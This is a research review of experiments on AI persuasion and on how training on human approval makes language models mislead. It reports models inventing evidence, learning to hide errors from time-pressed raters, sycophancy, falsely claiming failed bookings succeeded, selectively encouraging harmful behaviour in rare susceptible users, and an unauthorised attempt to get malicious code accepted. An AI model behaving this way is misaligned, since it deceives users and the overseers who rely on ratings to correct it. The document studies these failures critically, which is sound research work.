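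The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The instructions in both studies allowed the AI to invent evidence. The third added a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Software extracted the checkable claims that supported the AI's side, about a dozen per conversation, and used web searches to score each from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Claims below 40 counted as false.

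| Version of GPT-4o | AI's side | Change in belief (pp) | Average accuracy of claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, could invent evidence | For | +13.6 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| | Against | −12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Standard, could invent evidence | For | +11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| | Against | −12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | For | +4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| | Against | −11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

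Without the constraint, the AI was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting it, and the standard safeguards made no detectable difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

The misleading AI made many people slightly more credulous, but the accurate AI more often changed beliefs by a large amount, which the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

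People also liked the misleading AI more. In the first study, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory. They also found it more informative and more collaborative, but thought the two were about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a misleading conversation and by 0.37 after a debunking one. The second study found a similar difference in trust, though it could be due to chance.

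Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading AI may have seemed friendlier because participants had picked theories they half believed, so it was agreeing with them. Whatever the reason, these ratings are approval signals, and a developer who trained a model on them would reward the conversations that misled people. The extra trust could also matter later, since people who already trusted AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, although frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

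The damage was reversible. After a misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false claims, and a second AI with the full transcript rebutted those claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. This shows that people hadn't become attached to their new beliefs within a few minutes. Outside a study, people are unlikely to get such an immediate and detailed correction.

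### The truth constraint

The truth constraint cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds, with no statistically significant drop in the AI's ability to argue against the theories. In 14.8% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try to, and often ended up arguing against it. Participants' belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI promoted the theory but was only 64% as persuasive as it had been without the constraint. The figures suggest that these two changes each account for roughly half of the reduction, although Costello and colleagues credit mainly the first.

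The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited each study's participants separately, and those in the third study were about 11 years younger on average. Debunking worked about equally well in all three studies, so differences between the participants probably don't explain the result. The new instructions also removed the permission to invent evidence and added the demand for truth at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how an AI with neither instruction would behave.

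The fourth study repeated the experiment with four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased belief in the theories by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its supporting claims were false. The corresponding figures were 20.9 points and 82.1% for Grok 4, and 16.1 points and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The most persuasive model therefore had the lowest share of false claims.

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had its own truth constraint. It tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and refused in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and the participants it was supposed to make more convinced of the theory ended up 14.0 points less convinced. A developer can evidently build this behaviour into a capable model, but the other three models didn't have it.

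Requiring each claim to be true still leaves room for paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Even among the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The AI could mention a real government programme, leave out the context and let the participant draw the false conclusion. Persuaders who are free to lie seldom limit themselves to paltering. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, only 1.4% of conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, although people often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

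Sales talk can likewise mislead without many outright lies. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared how chatbots told to promote sponsored books described those books and the alternatives. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for the sponsored books, while caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for the alternatives. Outright fabrication was only 3 points more common for the sponsored books. A fact-checker would find few errors in such a conversation, even though the chatbot was steering the shopper throughout.

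### When truth helps

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, truth helped the AI mainly with people who were already confident. Everyone in the conspiracy studies was unsure to begin with, so those studies tested people for whom truth should help least. Their similar average effects therefore don't rule out that truth gives a persuader some advantage. But uncertain people are also the most likely to ask a chatbot.

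Some false claims are hard to defend for long. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day and reaches full size on day 10 was half that size on day 5, when the right answer is day 9. The model conceded in 54% of these conversations. Across all four experiments, which used GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5, the models conceded in 8.0% of their arguments for false answers, but in only one of 1,467 for true ones. Stating an answer without arguing for it was no more persuasive when the answer was true, so any advantage true answers have seems to come from the discussion.

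Human persuaders appeared to depend more than GPT-5 on arguing for the true answer. In the last experiment, humans won 65% of their arguments for true answers and 33% of those for false ones, while GPT-5 won 78% and 63%. This difference in dependence could be due to chance. If it is real, people are ordinarily protected from falsehood partly because other people defend it badly, and a fluent model removes some of that protection.

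The approval signal also matters. In the fourth conspiracy study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat and rated how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had far less effect. Claude and Grok raised the proportion who would publish a supporting post by 8.8 and 8.5 points, though these increases could be due to chance, and Gemini made no clear difference.

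People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, because sharing something false can hurt their reputation. A model trained on what people are willing to share might therefore stay more accurate than one trained on what they believe. However, nobody in this study published anything, and the participants judged their own posts rather than the AI's.

### The cost of keeping accuracy

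If readers don't reliably reward accuracy, developers have to add it to the objective. An instruction may be enough when training doesn't work against it, as with the truth constraint on GPT-4o. El and Zou's models were also instructed to stay faithful to their sources, but most became less accurate as they learned what the audience chose.

Wei and colleagues saw the same thing with their prosecutors. Before training, a full list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the unacceptable ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Adding practice on clean examples brought the reduction to between 16% and 45%. Once training on the juror's belief began, the models quickly went back to the prohibited tactics, sometimes after listing them correctly in their reasoning.

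Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of prohibited tactic that a judge model found in a trial. A prosecutor could gain at most 0.9 from the stubborn juror, so one fabrication could remove a third of that. The number of prohibited tactics fell by 55–72%, depending on the model and whether it had first practised on clean examples from a stronger model.

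The penalties also made the gain in persuasiveness smaller. The shift in the juror's belief grew by 26–49% over training. When belief was the only goal, it grew by 76% for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one. Tactics that distort the facts fell less than coercive ones, so accuracy improved less than the overall reduction suggests. The same judge imposed the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards, so the models may partly have learned to write things it didn't detect.

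Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made them nearly perfect at spotting invented evidence, but they used about as many prohibited tactics as before, so this training was not a substitute for the penalty.

Requiring accuracy seems to reduce persuasiveness less when the facts provide enough material to work with. In the conspiracy studies, requiring an AI to be truthful when arguing against the theories reduced its effect by at most a couple of points. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a system for writing property listings that handles factual accuracy separately from tailoring the text to the buyer. Potential home buyers preferred its listings to those of human experts 70% of the time, and the two were about equally accurate. This shows that an accurate system can outperform the people who usually do the job, but not how much more persuasive the system would have been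 if allowed to exaggerate.

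## How ordinary training on human ratings can produce misleading text

To reward a model for honest answers, a developer first needs someone to find out whether each answer is right. Thorough checking is slow and expensive, so developers usually pay people to judge each answer in a few minutes. These raters give an answer a low score if they spot an error, but if they miss the error they score the answer as if it were correct, and training then makes that kind of answer more common.

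Suppose an assistant answers 100 hard questions and gets 60 right. The raters approve those 60 and also 10 of the 40 wrong answers. Approval is 70%, and the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that readers judge to be right, is 25%. Training could raise approval to 80% by teaching the assistant to answer 10 more questions correctly. It could also reach 80% by making 10 more errors hard to spot, which would double the false acceptance rate to 50%. The developer sees the same approval score either way. If the remaining questions are beyond the assistant's ability, only hiding errors will raise the score. The selection argument about the phone shop therefore also applies when the developer and the raters all want the truth.

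### Raters with three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a reading task and a programming task. Each reading question had two possible answers and came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens. A small Llama 2 model chose an answer and argued for it. In the programming task, another small model wrote a Python program. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

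The researchers trained two versions of the reading model with PPO. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, human evaluators had checked programs in much the same way, by writing two or three simple tests.

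Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (pp) | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
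|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. False acceptance rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the abstract gives as percentages. Both are relative increases of about 60%.

The raters put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. Readers still used their full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model often argued for one answer and then defended the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read and often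 passed every test the programmers tried. One passed all of its programmer's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and a similar probe had scored 99.3% at spotting them, where guessing scores 50%. On the new programming model, the probe did little better than guessing. Perhaps nothing in the model's internal activity marked its wrong programs as wrong, so the probe had nothing to find.

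### Bugs in the reading experiment

In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major problems in the study's code. During training, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–89% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no passage at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it, which left little to learn except how to sound convincing. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

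They then corrected the version of the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at around 50%.

This rerun is also limited. It involved no human raters, so it doesn't measure false acceptance, and it covered only one of the three set-ups. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but the original model or instructions must also have contributed to the original result.

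The programming experiment had milder problems. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics didn't rerun this experiment and said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of its effect.

The critics published a reply from Wen and colleagues alongside their critique. Wen and colleagues said the flawed supervision was part of the design. They explained that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who can't check a long document in a few minutes. They added that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had never explicitly rewarded deception or trained the model on examples of it. They defended the word "unintended" but accepted that people may disagree about what it covers.

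The reply justifies withholding the passage from the reward model better than it justifies shortening it for the answering model. It is realistic to assume that raters are overworked, but a developer who wanted correct answers wouldn't withhold nine-tenths of the passage from the answering model. The paper had described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and hadn't mentioned either restriction.

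The incentive argument still holds, and even the critics call it clearly true. Raters also did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The reading experiments suggest that a model with almost no chance to learn the right answers can instead learn to sound right, and that this convinces people. They don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large it would be. The programming result is more credible, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the problems fixed.

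### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also reward an error because they believe it themselves. The best-documented result is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing data from human raters, the raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. These findings prompted much of the later work, including Shapira and colleagues' proof of when training amplifies sycophancy.

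On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

On May 2, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

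OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that it has become sycophantic.

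OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well. Its explanation of the change is an early assessment without figures, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Still, OpenAI added customer feedback to its training and got a more sycophantic model, much as Barnes had warned in 2021.

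### Where sycophancy starts

Training on approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Earlier studies disagreed about whether base models, which have learned only to predict text, are already sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the disagreement comes from measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer. That count depends both on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how sure the model was beforehand.

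To separate the two, they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability of each option. They define:

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose it gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, and the claim changes these to 50% and 40%. The gap falls from 2.08 to 0.22, a push of 1.86. This is a large push, but the model keeps its own answer, so a count of changed answers would not include it.

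The researchers tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training, on four sets of questions. Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Post-training changed the strength of this effect but didn't create it.

The researchers tested whether models would give in to an objection by replying to their answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, whatever its initial confidence. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones.

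Deferring to a professor can be reasonable, since professors are often right. Abandoning a correct answer is harder to defend when the objection comes with no reason or alternative answer, and that habit seems to come from post-training. But some of the post-trained models had only been through imitation training, so rewards based on ratings can't be the whole explanation, although the examples they imitated may have come from assistants trained on ratings. All the models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of how assistants behave in conversation.

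Sycophancy may also be several behaviours rather than one. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the right kind 57.8% of the time, while the three kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the 14th layer onward. Training away one kind could therefore leave the others in place. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticised existing research for not testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

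### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Most sycophancy tests report an average, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. (Carroll later co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment, so at least one of its critics took the underlying danger seriously.)

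The main model was Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. Other language models played the users in four settings: talking to a therapy chatbot, booking travel, asking for advice about a risky choice, and discussing politics. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted support for them. In political conversations, the model came to agree strongly even with extreme views.

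At first, every simulated user rewarded this kind of behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rated sensible advice highly, while a minority gave high ratings to responses that encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions left this out.

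Only about two in 100 randomly sampled conversations with this chatbot would involve a user it had learned to manipulate. The chatbot scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training.

The attempted fixes worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour but improved its scores on the standard tests. In another attempt, a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead. That behaviour would be harder to detect, because doubts about visiting New York in bad weather sound like ordinary advice.

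Asking the model to reason before it answered almost never stopped the harmful advice. Its reasoning nearly always justified the advice as good for the user, although nobody had trained the model on written reasoning.

The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to target users who reward harm, even when they are rare. It doesn't show how many real users would reward harm, because the researchers decided which users would. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Targeting should be harder with paid raters, because the model usually knows nothing about them, but it could still learn habits that win high ratings from raters in general.

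### Indifference to what the model knows

A model might give false answers after training because it has become confused about the facts, or because its answers no longer depend on them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tried to tell these apart with an experiment. A simulated shopper wanted a feature such as 5G but could see only the prices of three products. The assistant also had private information, which confirmed that the cheapest product had the feature, ruled it out or left it unclear. The researchers recorded how often the assistant claimed that this product had the feature, before and after RLHF.

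| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B. After training, the assistant usually said yes whatever its information showed, though it still did so less often when the product lacked the feature.

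Their Bullshit Index puts a number on how far a model's claims depend on the probabilities it gives them of being true:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the two. A perfectly sincere speaker or a consistent liar would score 0, and a speaker whose claims were uncorrelated with the probabilities would score 1.

Suppose an assistant assigns each of five phones a 90% chance of having 5G and each of five others a 10% chance. If it answers yes for the first five and no for the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also answers yes for four of the unlikely phones, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although its probabilities haven't changed.

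In the experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, by contrast, became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so training can probably damage a model's judgment as well as its honesty. The experiments used different models, tasks and measures, which makes it hard to tell when each effect occurs.

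RLHF also increased all four types of misleading text in the shopping conversations, with the largest increases for paltering (57.8%) and unverified claims (55.6%). The increases were only about 4–10% on two broader sets of questions, so most of the effect seems specific to the kind of conversation the model was trained on.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained its models on ratings from a larger Llama model playing a shopper, not from people, although the method is called RLHF. The simulated shopper compared conversations without seeing the product details, and gave its verdict before finding out whether the purchase met its needs. Real shoppers often give ratings under similar conditions, but the experiment can't show how strongly their ratings would favour false claims.

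The same paper does include a study in which 200 people shopped with help from chatbots trained on the simulated ratings. Participants read answers the chatbots had written in advance, rated the service out of 5, and rated it again after buyers found out whether their product met the requirements.

| When the simulated shopper gave its ratings | Participants' first rating | Rating after learning the outcome | Regretted buying |
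|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After seeing a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People's first ratings of the chatbots were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the more truthful one. The participants weren't spending their own money, and the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, but the difference was large after they learned the outcome.

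*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't fully separate the better answer from the more agreeable one. That may be true of ratings given immediately. But the more truthful chatbot was also trained on choices between two conversations, which suggests that what raters know when they choose matters a great deal, at least for claims whose truth becomes known later.

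### Training for warmth

Rewarding a style that tends to come with errors can also make a model less accurate, even if no one rewards a wrong answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this with five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies.

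The warm models made more errors on all four tests. Their error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models or conditions, since the average for every test was lower.

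The difference was larger when users seemed vulnerable. When users mentioned feeling sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users suggested a wrong answer, the difference was 11 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model, so not every personal remark widened it.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style to check whether any retraining would increase errors. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

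This was imitation training, so it doesn't show that human ratings make models warmer or that RLHF would cause the same loss of accuracy. The rewriting may also have softened some corrections along with the tone, and the models could then have learned directly from the examples to avoid contradicting people. Developers might still make the same mistake when they try to change only a model's style. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the loss of accuracy in the other four models.

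## Effects outside experiments

In most studies of how well language models persuade, researchers pay people to talk to the models. Meta's AdLlama test is a rare exception, because the people who clicked on the ads were ordinary Facebook users. Outside a study, people can ignore a message or close the window, so a model's influence depends on how many people will listen to it and how much it persuades those who do.

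Between September and November 2026, three writers argued that the laboratory results overstate AI's influence in the world. Simon considers persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Linch accepts that AI has beaten professionals in experiments, but gives more weight to how little influence it seems to have elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies doesn't translate to the real world.

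### Reaching people

Tadepalli's best evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026, when a few campaigns had chatbots canvass voters by text message. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which amounts to between 1,700 and 3,400 long exchanges per million voters. The chatbot could well have persuaded some of these people, because an hour is several times as long as a typical experimental conversation, though there may have been long gaps between texts. But even if one in ten of those who replied had switched candidates, that would be only 0.17% of the targeted voters.

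Campaigns that use AI to persuade voters still have to pay to reach them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter when that expense is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The campaign saves only about a quarter to a half, even though generating the model's side of a conversation costs very little.

Tadepalli also uses the election results to argue that AI-generated ads didn't change many minds late in the campaign. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on these ads, and Republicans, who did about 90% of the spending, lost badly. If the ads had swayed many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

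This is much weaker evidence than the reply rates. An ad with AI-generated pictures isn't a conversation, and a language model may not have written its argument. Any voters the ads won over early would already have shown up in the polls. Polls also miss for many reasons, such as wrong guesses about who will vote. A four-point miss could easily hide an effect of half a point in the other direction.

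Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trusted source and probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. An expert who commented on the 2025 *Science* experiments for Science Media Centre Spain added that participants also differed from voters in a real campaign because they had given informed consent and been briefed. The point about weak beliefs is partly a guess. In the *Science* experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI changed their views a lot, but someone can disagree with a policy without caring much about it.

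The effects fade over the following months, as they did in the debate experiments. This matters less to a campaign, which needs them to last only until people vote.

### From opinions to actions

Most experiments measure opinions, but campaigns and sellers usually want people to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. The eight petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only completed signatures. Participants whom the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second,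 than those who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

Conversations with AI can affect what people do as well as their ratings on a scale. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, but a second study with eight persuasion strategies also found no clear link.

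Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. An instruction that let the AI combine several techniques, such as appealing to emotion and helping people plan when to act, raised signing by 23.7 points. The versions that participants felt they learned more from also tended to change opinions more (r = 0.87), but they did not tend to raise signing more (r = −0.15).

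The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who already had and didn't need more reasons to agree. Packing a message with claims may therefore help change opinions but do little to increase signatures. A model trained on signatures might learn quite different wording from one trained on changes of opinion.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and the donations in the experiment with professional canvassers were at most £1. Linch doubts that those results would apply to ordinary donations. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree with the sceptics about attention. They paid participants to engage with the AI, and suggest that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour may be getting people to engage at all.

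### Covert persuasion

In 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI arguments on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. According to Linch, they used GPT-4o to write replies for the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and posted them from anonymous accounts. The accounts seem to have ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users in how often they changed people's minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments against human ones from the same forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile.

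The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in research or to read invented testimony about sexual violence. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

Nobody had paid these users for their attention, which removes one of the sceptics' objections. But they were easy to reach, because the forum's members come to have their views challenged. The accounts' high percentile is also a ranking against other users, not the share of readers they convinced. Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That seems right, but the lying also makes the result harder to interpret, because a reader who trusted a supposed abuse counsellor may have been responding more to the false identity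 than to the argument.

Governments and political groups have also used AI covertly, with little visible success in the cases Tadepalli describes. OpenAI's first report on influence operations covered five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, meaning none had drawn much engagement from real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because no one else was replying.

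These were the operations OpenAI caught, and a company is more likely to catch clumsy ones. An operator can also run an open model on private computers, where no AI company sees the text. OpenAI's first report of this kind dates from 2024, so it is also poor evidence of what models in late 2026 can do.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's overview of two years of its research, describes more recent misuse. It cites Google on state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, a United Nations counter-terrorism body on extremist groups that used AI to expand recruitment, and OpenAI on influence operations that produced content quickly in many languages. The institute also had an incident in summer 2026, when a model in a cybersecurity test tried, without authorisation,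 to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute has said that no harm resulted.

AISI cautions that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is. But the examples do illustrate why failed political campaigns are weak evidence about fraud. Someone applying for a job under a false identity already has the recruiter's attention and has to convince only one employer. Tadepalli explicitly limits the sceptical argument to politics and social media, so it doesn't cover most scams.

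The institute's own evidence comes from dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. Its researchers helped run the 2025 *Science* experiments, the contests with expert persuaders and the petition studies, which together had about 64,000 participants. Most of the 80,000 were therefore probably paid volunteers in the kind of study that the sceptics question. The large samples make the laboratory effects more certain, but the setting is no more realistic.

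### Assistants that people already use

A campaign has to interrupt people to get their attention, but an assistant already has it because they asked for help. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied this kind of influence at Anthropic. They asked 50 professionals in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In a task that took about an hour, the analysts had to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

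The analysis required four choices, each between two defensible options, such as which measure of productivity to use. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time; if it had no influence, this would be 50%. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations just from which options the agent had favoured, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, chosen at random, but this had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

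More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent argued honestly and neither option was wrong, so this isn't a case of text becoming less true. Following its suggestion may also have been a sensible way to save time on a fictional problem, and Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The study was small, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the gap between 86% and 50% is too large to put down to chance.

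The result weakens the argument from attention, at least for assistants. It also suggests that asking people what influenced them will miss much of the influence. If an assistant used at thousands of companies had learned to favour one kind of answer because users liked it, those users might sincerely describe the resulting decisions as their own.

### What would settle the question

The lack of visible AI persuasion is reasonable evidence against very large effects, because someone would probably have noticed if chatbots could reliably move a national electorate by ten points. It is weak evidence against smaller effects, because covert persuaders try not to be noticed and many things besides AI affect how people vote.

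Suppose, as before, that a chatbot texts voters, 1.7% reply, and one in ten of those who reply switches candidates. If a researcher texted one random group of voters and not another, the expected difference between the groups would be 0.17 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researcher would need about 1.4 million voters in each group.

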